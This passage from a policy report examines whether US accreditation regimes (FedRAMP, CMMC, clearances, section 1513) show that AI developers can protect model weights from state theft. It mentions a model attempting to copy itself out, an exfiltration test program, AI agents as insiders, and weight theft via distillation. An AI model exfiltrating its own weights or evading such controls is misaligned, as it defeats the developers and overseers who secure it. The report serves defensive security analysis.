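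Secrecy would be a serious obstacle, because the agencies would have to share victims' names, which contractors and intelligence officials prefer to protect. Publishing the effect of each requirement would also help foreign intelligence services decide which defenses to ignore. A government team with access to all the records could publish only the overall difference in intrusion rates and keep the rest classified.

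The Senate Armed Services Committee's inquiry tried the first step on a small scale. It took a year, according to the committee's *SASC investigation finds Chinese intrusions into key defense contractors*. The staff collected records from the command, 11 contractors and four other government agencies, and found that the rules had never prevented defense agencies from telling the command about these intrusions. For a full study, the agencies would also have to label intrusions consistently enough for researchers to match them, and the Defense Security Service's records were not consistent enough for that.

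## Which of these accreditations do AI developers hold or face?

AI developers encountered federal security rules later than weapons makers did, mostly by selling chat services and model access over the internet. The accreditations they advertise are therefore mainly cloud authorizations, and many of these belong to the company that hosts the model rather than its developer.

### Whose authorization it is

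Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, lists its options for public agencies in *Claude for government*. It notes that FedRAMP and the Defense Department's Impact Levels apply to cloud services, and that a model is only a software component. Claude therefore has no authorization of its own, and agencies have to use it inside a cloud service that has one.

Claude for Government, Anthropic's product for agencies and contractors, runs inside the FedRAMP High boundary of the software company Palantir, and the FedRAMP Marketplace lists it under Palantir's name. Amazon and Google also host Claude in their authorized clouds. Amazon received its approvals in 2025, Washington Technology reported in *AWS GovCloud gets high-level security approvals for Anthropic and Meta AI models* (2025).

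OpenAI obtained an authorization in its own name. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that ChatGPT Enterprise and the API through which other software uses its models had received a Moderate authorization under FedRAMP 20x. FedRAMP had put ChatGPT Enterprise first on its list of priority services. Companies on the list could apply at any time and get extra help beforehand but had to meet the same initial requirements as other applicants. For sensitive work, OpenAI offers agencies a separate product, ChatGPT Gov, and Amazon's government cloud.

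| Service | Whose authorization | FedRAMP level | Defense Department Impact Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Enterprise and API, government versions | OpenAI | Moderate (20x) | None announced with it |
| Claude for Government | Palantir | High | Not approved for Level 5 |
| Claude in Amazon Bedrock, government regions | Amazon | High | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Claude on Google's Vertex AI | Google | High | Level 2, for the least sensitive data |
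| Meta's Llama in Amazon Bedrock | Amazon | High | Levels 4 and 5 |
| Claude Enterprise | None | None; Anthropic is seeking Moderate | None |
| Anthropic's own API | None | None | None |

The table omits xAI and Google's own Gemini models, so it is no evidence that they lack authorizations.

The same model can be acceptable for a file in one service but not in another. For example, Anthropic accepts a drawing of a missile part that is CUI in Claude for Government, but if the drawing also falls under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the export rules for weapons, Anthropic sends the customer to Bedrock in Amazon's government regions. Claude Enterprise has no authorization, even when a customer buys it through Amazon's online marketplace.

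Claude Enterprise has a letter from an outside firm about Revision 3 of NIST SP 800-171, which customers can read under a nondisclosure agreement. Anthropic wrote in an earlier version of its FAQ that the product met the requirements for CUI because of this letter. In the current version, Anthropic cautions that the letter is not a government authorization or a CMMC certification and leaves customers to judge. Defense contractors have reason to be careful, because FedRAMP Moderate, the standard that clause 7012 sets for their cloud providers, has many more controls than NIST SP 800-171.

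Authorization doesn't guarantee that the Department will allow a product. In March 2026, after a dispute over contract terms, the Department designated Anthropic a supply chain risk. According to Anthropic, the designation now applies to Claude's use as a direct part of the Department's contracts and subcontracts. A federal court in California ruled one designation unlawful in August, but in September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a separate one, 2–1. A contractor could therefore find Claude in a cloud approved for Level 5 and still be unable to use it on a Department contract.

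### What lies inside the boundary

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and API Platform for FedRAMP* describes the authorized products as separate versions with fewer features than the commercial ones. Software that uses the API must send every request to a designated government address. Requests sent to the ordinary address by mistake are outside the authorized service, even though OpenAI may process them with the same model.

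Agencies can also read the service's Minimum Assessment Scope, which defines what the assessment had to cover. In Claude for Government, users' sign-ins and the model's answers pass through Palantir's boundary.

The full security packages are not public, so the table below is an inference from these product descriptions.

| What the developer has | Is it inside the boundary? |
|---|---|
| Government users' questions, files and answers | Yes |
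| The servers that run the model for them | Yes |
| The copy of the model on those servers | Yes, as part of the service |
| Copies that serve commercial customers | Usually not |
| Computers that train new models | Usually not |
| Research code and unreleased models | Usually not |
| Employees' laptops | Probably only those of people who administer the government service |

A model consists mainly of its weights, the numbers it learned in training, so anyone who copies them has the model. Anthropic says new Claude models typically reach Claude for Government shortly after their commercial release. By then, at least one other copy is running outside Palantir's boundary, and the computers that trained the model held a copy before that. To an assessor, a new model is much like a software update from an outside vendor.

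Amazon's service for running Llama is authorized at FedRAMP High, even though Meta has published Llama's weights and nobody needs to steal them. The authorization is meant to protect what the government types into the model and the answers it gets back.

### What defense contracts add

CUI can end up on an AI developer's systems in several ways, each with different rules. If the Department's own staff put it into a chat service, the service needs the right Impact Level. If a machine shop pastes in a drawing, the shop must make sure the service matches FedRAMP Moderate. If the Department gives a developer CUI to adapt or test a model, the developer, like any other contractor, must meet the 110 requirements on the network where it keeps the files.

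A developer in that position must also be prepared to help investigators after a cyber incident. Mondaq's *Pentagon Suspends CMMC Phase 2 Requirements And Launches Review Of Cybersecurity Certification* (2026) notes that clause 7012 requires contractors to preserve images of affected systems, give access to information and equipment, and pass the clause down to certain subcontractors.

These duties apply only where there is CUI, so a developer could meet all of them by keeping the Department's files in an enclave and leaving its commercial weights outside. A model adapted with the Department's CUI is a harder case, but there is a good argument for treating its weights as CUI, because the developer made it for the government and it might reproduce parts of the text it learned from. Even then, anyone who stole the original commercial model would have most of what the developer built.

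The contract terms that have drawn the most public attention cover how the Department may use the models. According to Inside Government Contracts' *Pentagon Releases Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2026), the Department planned to add language permitting "any lawful use" of AI systems but had not yet released the wording.

### Classified networks and clearances

Some models already run on classified networks. Anthropic says Claude is available in Amazon's cloud regions for secret and top secret work, and it makes a separate set of models, Claude Gov, for such environments. Its product table lists the classified status of Claude for Government as "in pilot". LexBlog describes GenAI.mil, a project in the Department's 2026 AI strategy, as offering AI models to military and civilian staff at all classification levels.

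An AI developer's model can run on a classified network even if the developer holds no facility clearance. Amazon operates the classified cloud regions, and a copy of the model can run there without the developer's staff seeing the secrets that users give it. The developer would need a clearance if its staff had to work with classified information, for example to find out why the model gives poor answers about a secret program.

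Anthropic's government page lists no facility clearance, but this is weak evidence that the company lacks one, because the page is written for software buyers. A cleared developer could have 50 engineers in an accredited room and still train its commercial models on an ordinary corporate network that the government has not approved.

### What section 1513 orders

President Trump signed the defense authorization act for fiscal year 2026 on December 18, 2025. Section 1513, reproduced in U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to develop a broader framework of cybersecurity and physical security standards for the AI systems the Department acquires.

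The framework must cover these threats, among others:

- theft or accidental exposure of AI systems or data
- tampering by adversaries
- risks in the supply chain, including counterfeit parts and data poisoning, in which someone corrupts the data a model learns from
- risks to and from the Department's own workforce, including insiders

The list's item on insiders names only the Department's workforce, though an engineer at an AI company is at least as well placed to copy a model's weights. The list is not exhaustive, so the Department can include developers' staff, but Congress did not explicitly require it to.

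For AI developers, the definitions are the most important part of the statute. It defines a covered technology as an AI system that the Department acquires, together with the components involved in developing and deploying it. These components include source code, weights, training data, details of methods and algorithms, and the software used to evaluate the system. Most of them fall outside a typical FedRAMP boundary.

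However, the definition doesn't cover an unreleased model that the Department hasn't acquired, even if it is the company's most capable. The requirements also apply only to a "covered entity", meaning one that develops, deploys, stores or hosts the technology under a contract or other agreement with the Department. A developer that sells only through Amazon or Palantir might have no such agreement. The Department could close that gap by making the hosts pass the requirements down to developers, as clause 7012 does for some subcontractors, but section 1513 doesn't mention subcontractors.

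Protection must be proportional to the harm that theft or tampering would cause, with priority for the most capable systems, which skilled attackers are most likely to want. For these systems, the strictest requirements must provide protection "similar to the protection offered by national security systems". That legal category includes classified systems and systems that command military forces, so these requirements could be much stricter than CMMC Level 3.

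Congress also told the Department to weigh any slowing of AI development against the security benefits and to tailor the requirements narrowly to each company's work. For instance, a firm that only hosts a model shouldn't face rules written for a firm that trains it.

The Department must use existing standards as far as feasible, including NIST's SP 800 series, and build the framework by extending existing programs such as CMMC. It must then amend DFARS "or take other similar action" to bind contractors. The implementation plan must include ways to measure effectiveness, which CMMC lacked at first.

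### Deadlines and progress

Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* (2026) notes that section 1513 sets no deadline for the framework or the contract rules. The only date it sets is for a status update, which the Department had to send to the congressional defense committees by June 16, 2026, 180 days after enactment. The law doesn't require the Department to publish the update.

The law firm also notes that CMMC took nearly six years to move from an annual defense act into contracts. At the same pace, the AI rules would reach contracts around the end of 2031.

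In *The NDAA* (July 2026), Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold still treated the framework as forthcoming. They doubted that the Department would give security much weight, because Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 9 AI strategy memo included the line "speed wins". They urged Congress to review the June update closely.

Other instructions overlap with section 1513. U.S. Congress' *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512*, a companion provision, deals with the Department's own AI security policy and required a report by August 31, 2026. On June 5, Trump signed a national security memorandum directing agencies to guard advanced models and the data centers behind them from foreign adversaries, according to Government Executive's *Trump memo pushes national security agencies to move faster on AI* (2026). The memorandum also gave defense and intelligence officials 120 days, until October 3, to revise their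 purchasing so that they could quickly adopt the newest models from several companies.

Contractors' 72-hour reports mainly cover systems that hold CUI, so a contractor might not have to report the theft of commercial weights from another network. A pending bill, the U.S. Senate's *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026* (2026), would define security failures at AI contractors more specifically. Its definition of a "covered incident" includes the theft of model weights, credible evidence of attempted theft, and a model's own attempt to copy itself out. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand introduced the bill on June 2, and the Senate referred it to its Armed Services Committee.

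### What the CMMC suspension changes

The Department suspended CMMC's outside assessments less than seven months after Congress told it, in Section 1513, to extend CMMC to AI. Section 1513 is a statute, so the suspension doesn't cancel it, and the Department could still build on clause 7012 and the self-assessments. But if the Department extended CMMC as it now operates, AI developers would assess themselves, and none would face Level 3.

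The two policies also have different aims. The Department of War (2026) wants its review of CMMC to lower barriers for "non-traditional" businesses. Many AI developers are new to defense work, so the Department may be reluctant to impose more security rules on them.

Still, the shortage of private assessors, one of the Department's reasons for the pause, hardly applies here, because only a handful of companies build the most capable models. Mondaq reports that the Department will continue some government-led assessments during the suspension, so it could send DIBCAC to those companies. But the 110 requirements for CUI don't address training systems or weights, so the Department would need another standard to assess them against.

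### The October 2026 study

The Department is also looking for easier ways to bring commercial AI onto classified networks. In a memo dated October 27, 2026, Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, ordered the Pentagon's Science, Technology and Innovation Board to study the issue. MeriTalk reports that the study must begin by November 26 and finish within 12 months unless the board gets an extension.

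The board will examine how vendors obtain authorization, network access and accounts, what physical facilities they need, and how they could reach customers' data on classified networks. It will also consider whether DFARS and the Department's financial rules suit purchases of this kind, and what keeps small and non-traditional companies out.

On security, the board will assess whether a common or reciprocal authorization is feasible for services that several military departments and defense intelligence organizations use at once. Under a reciprocal authorization, one organization would accept another's approval. This would spare an AI company repeated reviews, but every organization could end up relying on a weak first review, a risk already seen in FedRAMP.

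The Department will need to be careful about vendor access, because a developer may want to see the conversations in which its model failed, and on a classified network those could contain secrets. It could allow only cleared staff to read them, or require the developer to diagnose the fault without them. Microsoft's digital escorts show the risk of relying on a cleared go-between who doesn't understand the work.

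## What would accreditation prove about an AI developer's resistance to theft by a state?

If the Pentagon's study leads to easier accreditation, more AI developers will be able to advertise that they are accredited. A customer or a member of Congress may want to know whether accreditation shows that a foreign intelligence service couldn't steal the developer's model weights.

A developer could pass every regime, including the CMMC levels that the Department has suspended. It might keep the Department's files in an enclave, sell a government version of its chatbot through an authorized cloud, and have a few cleared engineers who work on a classified system. It could still train its models on its ordinary research network, where hundreds of employees use them.

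### What an outsider could infer

| The developer has | An outsider could infer | That doesn't show the weights are safe, because |
|---|---|---|
| A self-assessed score under the DFARS cyber clauses | The developer must report incidents affecting CUI within 72 hours and risks a lawsuit if it knowingly gave a false score | Nobody outside the company checked the score, which covers only the network that holds CUI |
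| A CMMC Level 2 certificate | A private assessor found that a particular system met all or nearly all of the 110 requirements on a particular date | The developer could leave its training computers outside the boundary |
| CMMC Level 3 | Government assessors also found threat hunters, round-the-clock monitoring and yearly penetration tests | The developer can pass even if the testers broke in easily, and the boundary may be smaller still |
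| FedRAMP High for the government chatbot | An approved firm tested the service against about 400 controls, and a copy of the weights is inside the boundary | Other copies serve commercial customers and researchers |
| A facility clearance and an approved classified system | Officials examined the company's owners and managers, and government inspectors may arrive unannounced | Neither approval covers copies on unclassified systems |

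These findings have some value, because a company that must admit inspectors, report incidents and sign statements it can be sued over has more reason to be careful than most software companies.

But a thief needs only one copy of the weights and will presumably look for the one with the weakest protection, so a developer can lose them even if its other defenses are thorough. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), which drew on interviews with about 30 experts from government, the security industry and AI companies, makes this point.

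### How weights differ from weapon drawings

CUI consists of many documents that contractors pass down the supply chain, so a thief who breaks into one machine shop may get the drawings for one part. A model's weights are a single object, and a thief who copies them has most of what the developer spent its money on. RAND cites estimated training costs of $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. To use stolen weights, the thief needs only enough computing power to run the model and its basic design, which may be possible to infer from the weights.

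The size of the weights helps the defender because larger files take longer to steal. The largest models took up terabytes by 2024. The intruders at QinetiQ removed about 80 megabytes a day in 2009, and at that rate a one-terabyte model would take 34 years to copy. But the hackers who broke into the Navy contractor took 614 gigabytes in two months at most, and at that rate they could have copied the same model in a little over three months.

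Size therefore protects the weights only if the developer limits how much data can leave. RAND suggests using hardware, such as low-bandwidth cables, to cap the total at around 5 percent of the weights' size per year. At that rate, a full copy would take 20 years to steal. A thief might not need a full copy, because a model still works fairly well when each of its numbers is rounded to four bits, and even a quarter of some models might be useful. RAND therefore advises assuming that the useful part is at most a tenth of the stored file, which cuts the time to two years or less. None of the accreditation regimes sets a limit tied to the size of a model.

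Other differences help the attacker. A contractor can lock a drawing away when nobody needs it, but a developer keeps its weights loaded on thousands of accelerators, the specialized chips that run AI models. Encryption protects the weights in storage, but the chips normally have to decrypt them to run the model.

Confidential computing processes data in a part of the chip that the rest of the machine can't read. The experts RAND consulted agreed overwhelmingly that it was important, though it wasn't ready for everyday use in mid-2024. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, March 2026) still reported gaps. On Nvidia's Blackwell chips, for example, the protection depended partly on the host computer's main processor, and commercial products did not claim to withstand physical attacks.

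The software around the weights also changes daily as researchers write new code, so an assessor might check a version that they replace the following week. Researchers also build on large open-source packages. RAND expected popular machine-learning platforms to fail a strict security review because they depend on so much outside code. Many tools for debugging models or studying their inner workings give the user full access to the weights.

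Developers hire researchers from many countries, and clearance rules generally require US citizenship, so a developer could not simply clear its whole research team. AI agents that write and run code inside the boundary are also insiders, but rules written for people don't cover them, because an agent has no citizenship, debts or past employers to check.

Someone can imitate a model by training another model on a large number of its answers, without breaking into anything. RAND includes this method, called distillation, among 38 ways to steal or reproduce weights. Machine shops don't have this problem, because a customer can't reconstruct a drawing by asking the shop questions. A CMMC assessor would find no failed control, because the imitator would be using the product as the developer intended.

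### Which security level each regime reaches

RAND defined five security levels by the attackers a system could probably stop. SL1 covers amateurs, and SL2 covers most professional hackers looking for easy targets. SL3 covers criminal syndicates and insiders. SL4 covers most standard operations by the leading state hacking groups, and SL5 covers the few operations that the most capable states make their top priority. Thiergart and colleagues compare such an operation to a project in which 1,000 people, with skills years ahead of public expertise, spend years and up to $1 billion.

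For each level, RAND's authors listed the measures they considered a minimum, and some of these come from the accreditation regimes.

| Regime | Where RAND's authors put its controls | Level it plausibly reaches alone |
|---|---|---|
| CMMC Level 2 | One measure in SL3 | About SL2, for the assessed network |
| CMMC Level 3 | One measure in SL3 | SL2 to SL3, for the assessed network |
| FedRAMP High | One measure in SL4 | SL2 to SL3, for the authorized service |
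| Accreditation for top secret compartmented information | One measure in SL5 | Perhaps SL4, for the classified system |

The middle column is the RAND team's judgment. The last column is an inference from what each regime leaves out, and nobody has tested it. SL3, for instance, requires testing by an elite outside team, software that lets researchers use the weights without copying them, and a limit of 20 people who can make copies. A developer could meet all 110 requirements for CUI without doing any of this.

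The higher levels also require several independent layers of defense, each of which should hold even if all the others fail. SL3 requires two, SL4 four and SL5 eight.

Not everyone would place the regimes this way. CMMC Level 3 draws on a NIST supplement aimed at state attackers, but RAND expected the level to be useful against "persistent nonstate actors". *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (2025) offers that supplement and the federal high-impact baseline as alternatives for protecting unreleased weights, although RAND put the regimes that draw on them, CMMC Level 3 and FedRAMP High, at different levels. The experts behind the RAND study disagreed most about the top levels. Some thought SL3 would be enough against any attacker, while others said no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation.

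RAND wrote in 2024 that reaching SL5 was "currently not possible" and would probably require help from the national security agencies. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues, wants developers to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029.

The draft adds to NIST's SP 800-53 controls, and the group plans to base the full version on the Defense Department's Impact Level 6, which covers clouds that hold secret information and incorporates FedRAMP High. An accredited developer would therefore already have done part of the work, at least for the systems inside its accreditation boundary.

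### How much a certificate should change an outsider's estimate

Before learning about any certificate, an outsider should probably doubt that a given developer could resist a priority state operation. RAND's judgment and one developer's own policy both support this. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes Anthropic's security standard at the time, which covered state-sponsored programs only if they used broad, untargeted techniques. Anthropic expected to need a higher standard against states that set out to steal its weights.

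The calculation below uses an invented starting estimate of 5 percent. It assumes that 95 percent of resistant developers and 70 percent of vulnerable ones would obtain a certificate. The second figure is high because a rich company can usually pass an assessment of its CUI network even if it protects its weights poorly.

Out of 1,000 such developers, 50 would be resistant, and about 48 of those would pass. Of the 950 vulnerable ones, 665 would pass. A certified developer therefore has about a 6.7 percent chance (48 in 713) of being resistant. On average, 2.5 resistant developers and 285 vulnerable ones would fail, so a developer that fails has about a 0.9 percent chance of being resistant.

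An outsider would learn more from a developer failing accreditation than from it passing. Failure cuts the odds of resistance to a sixth of their previous value, while passing raises them by only about a third. A company that can't keep former employees off its network is unlikely to stop a foreign intelligence service, but thousands of companies could meet that requirement and still have their model weights stolen. An outsider learns less from a failure caused by a technicality, such as using encryption software without federal validation.

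The result depends mostly on how many vulnerable developers pass.

| Vulnerable developers that pass | Chance of resistance after passing | Chance of resistance after failing |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 5.3% | 2.6% |
| 70% | 6.7% | 0.9% |
| 30% | 14% | 0.4% |
| 5% | 50% | 0.3% |

If the developer is allowed to keep its weights outside the accreditation boundary, the 90 percent row is probably closer to the truth than the 70 percent row. For an accredited developer to have an even chance of resisting theft by a state, the assessment would have to fail 19 out of 20 vulnerable developers.

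If a developer passed four regimes and each gave independent evidence with the 70 percent figure, the estimate would rise to about 15 percent. The actual rise would be smaller because the regimes draw on the same NIST catalog, so a second or third certificate mostly repeats the evidence from the first.

### The case for extending the regimes

In section 1513, Congress has already directed the Department to extend its frameworks to the AI it acquires. *Eight Ways the President Can Secure U.S. AI Companies* (Feldman, Xiao and Dagher, 2026) argues that Washington should go further and treat the security of leading AI laboratories as a national security responsibility instead of a private business decision. An article in War on the Rocks points out that secure data centers and supply chains take years to build, while models improve within months.

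One benefit of the existing regimes is that they set a minimum standard of security. The experts RAND interviewed agreed that modern, well-run basic systems, which let security staff control and monitor a network, are important. The 110 requirements cover much of what such systems need. A minimum standard would also help against criminals and disgruntled employees, who could sell or publish stolen weights.

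Liability is another benefit of accreditation, but under the current clauses it would seldom cover the weights. The False Claims Act could penalize a developer over its weights only if the developer had broken a promise about the weights themselves. Reporting requirements have the same limitation. *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight* (Vincent, 2026) describes a bill that would create new reporting requirements for the Department's large AI contractors, along with voluntary guidance.

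The best argument for facility clearances is probably that they give companies access to counterintelligence help. Officials can give classified warnings to a company's cleared managers even if its product isn't classified, so a developer could benefit without clearing its research staff. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests that developers may need advice from intelligence and security agencies to reach SL4 and SL5. Thiergart and colleagues ask whether a private company can vet its staff well enough for SL5, and mention classified contracts as one way to involve the government.

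### The case against

The price of an assessment matters to a small AI company but hardly to one that spends hundreds of millions of dollars on training. Slower research would be a bigger problem for large developers, and it would come mainly from measures that current accreditation regimes don't require.

The SL5 draft by Thiergart and colleagues would restrict researchers heavily. It would keep any system with direct access to the most sensitive weights inside a "Weight Enclave" in a single building. Researchers couldn't write and run code interactively there, because the developer would have to test and sign every program first. A developer that trains one model across several sites might have to stop doing so.

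Some of the experts RAND consulted insisted that weights can't be secure unless a developer cuts the number of people with access to a few dozen or fewer, while others called that unnecessary or impractical.

Critics can also object that accreditation would create false assurance. Developers can tolerate the current regimes partly because these don't cover model weights, and a customer who sees "FedRAMP High" may not know that. RAND warns that an overly prescriptive framework can shift an organization's attention from its particular needs to a fixed list of requirements. A security team that spends a year documenting its CUI enclave has less time to reduce the number of copies of its weights.

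There is also a political objection. In *Locked Down*, Leicht accepts that the security risks are real but warns that a state lockdown of AI could concentrate power in ways that are hard to reverse and put the technology in the hands of intelligence agencies or capricious political appointees. He wants security measures that distribute some of that power. Clearances raise this concern directly because the government decides who may hold one.

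A standard written for AI developers would avoid some of these problems. *AI Integrity* (2026) proposes that NIST and the government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation write a voluntary standard in phases, starting with weaker attackers and working up to the most capable states. But a voluntary standard may not attract the developers with the weakest security.

### What a useful accreditation would need

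The accreditation boundary should include every system that holds a copy of the weights or runs code with direct access to one, whether or not that system holds government files. In the SL5 draft, Weight Enclaves sit inside a larger network with no outside connections, and a physical bandwidth limit restricts what can leave each enclave.

That network is for training, research and the developer's internal use of its models. Models that the public uses over the internet are harder to protect. RAND proposed sealed devices that run a model but can't output its weights, but knew of none that existed. *AI Security Priorities* (2026) also recommends hardware that keeps custody of the weights, and calls protecting weights from top-tier adversaries one of the hardest problems in AI security.

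Even a perfect boundary around the weights would not protect the techniques used to train them. According to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), those techniques are spread across code, documents and people's memories, and an employee can give some of them away in a brief conversation.

The SL5 draft adapts the standards for secure rooms but lets the developer's own chief security officer or site security manager accredit the facility, rather than requiring a government assessor. That may be good enough for a company that wants to protect itself, but an outsider has more reason to doubt the accreditation, because at Y-12 the government based its excellent ratings largely on the contractors' assessments of themselves.

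*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) calls for independent examiners inside AI companies and points to the Pentagon's practice of stationing staff in weapons plants. The government would need legal authority to send examiners to a developer that has no suitable contract. The executive order of June 2, 2026, asks developers to share advanced models before release, but sharing is voluntary and the order authorizes no mandatory licensing, according to Mondaq's *New Executive Order Sets Voluntary Framework For AI Oversight And Cybersecurity*.

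Assessors should test whether anyone can get the weights out. RAND's SL4 benchmark includes a program, placed next to the weights, that repeatedly tries to copy itself to an internet address, and a team that starts on the server where the weights are stored and looks for ways to get data off it. At SL3, outside testers already get employee credentials, the system's design and code, and substantial funding.

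Tests like these could change an outsider's estimate far more than a certificate does. Suppose a resistant developer keeps out each team of testers 95 percent of the time and a vulnerable one 30 percent of the time. If three teams work independently and all fail to get in, the estimated chance that the developer is resistant rises from 5 percent to about 63 percent.

If three test teams failed, that would be good evidence that the developer could resist professional hackers, but weaker evidence that it could resist a priority state operation, because the testers won't be as capable as the state. Ten people working for eight weeks put in 80 person-weeks, while 1,000 people working for two years put in 104,000, or 1,300 times as many. To judge resistance to a state, assessors would also have to check limits that don't depend on the attacker's skill, such as how much data the cables leaving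 the enclave can physically carry, and make sure the data has no other way out.
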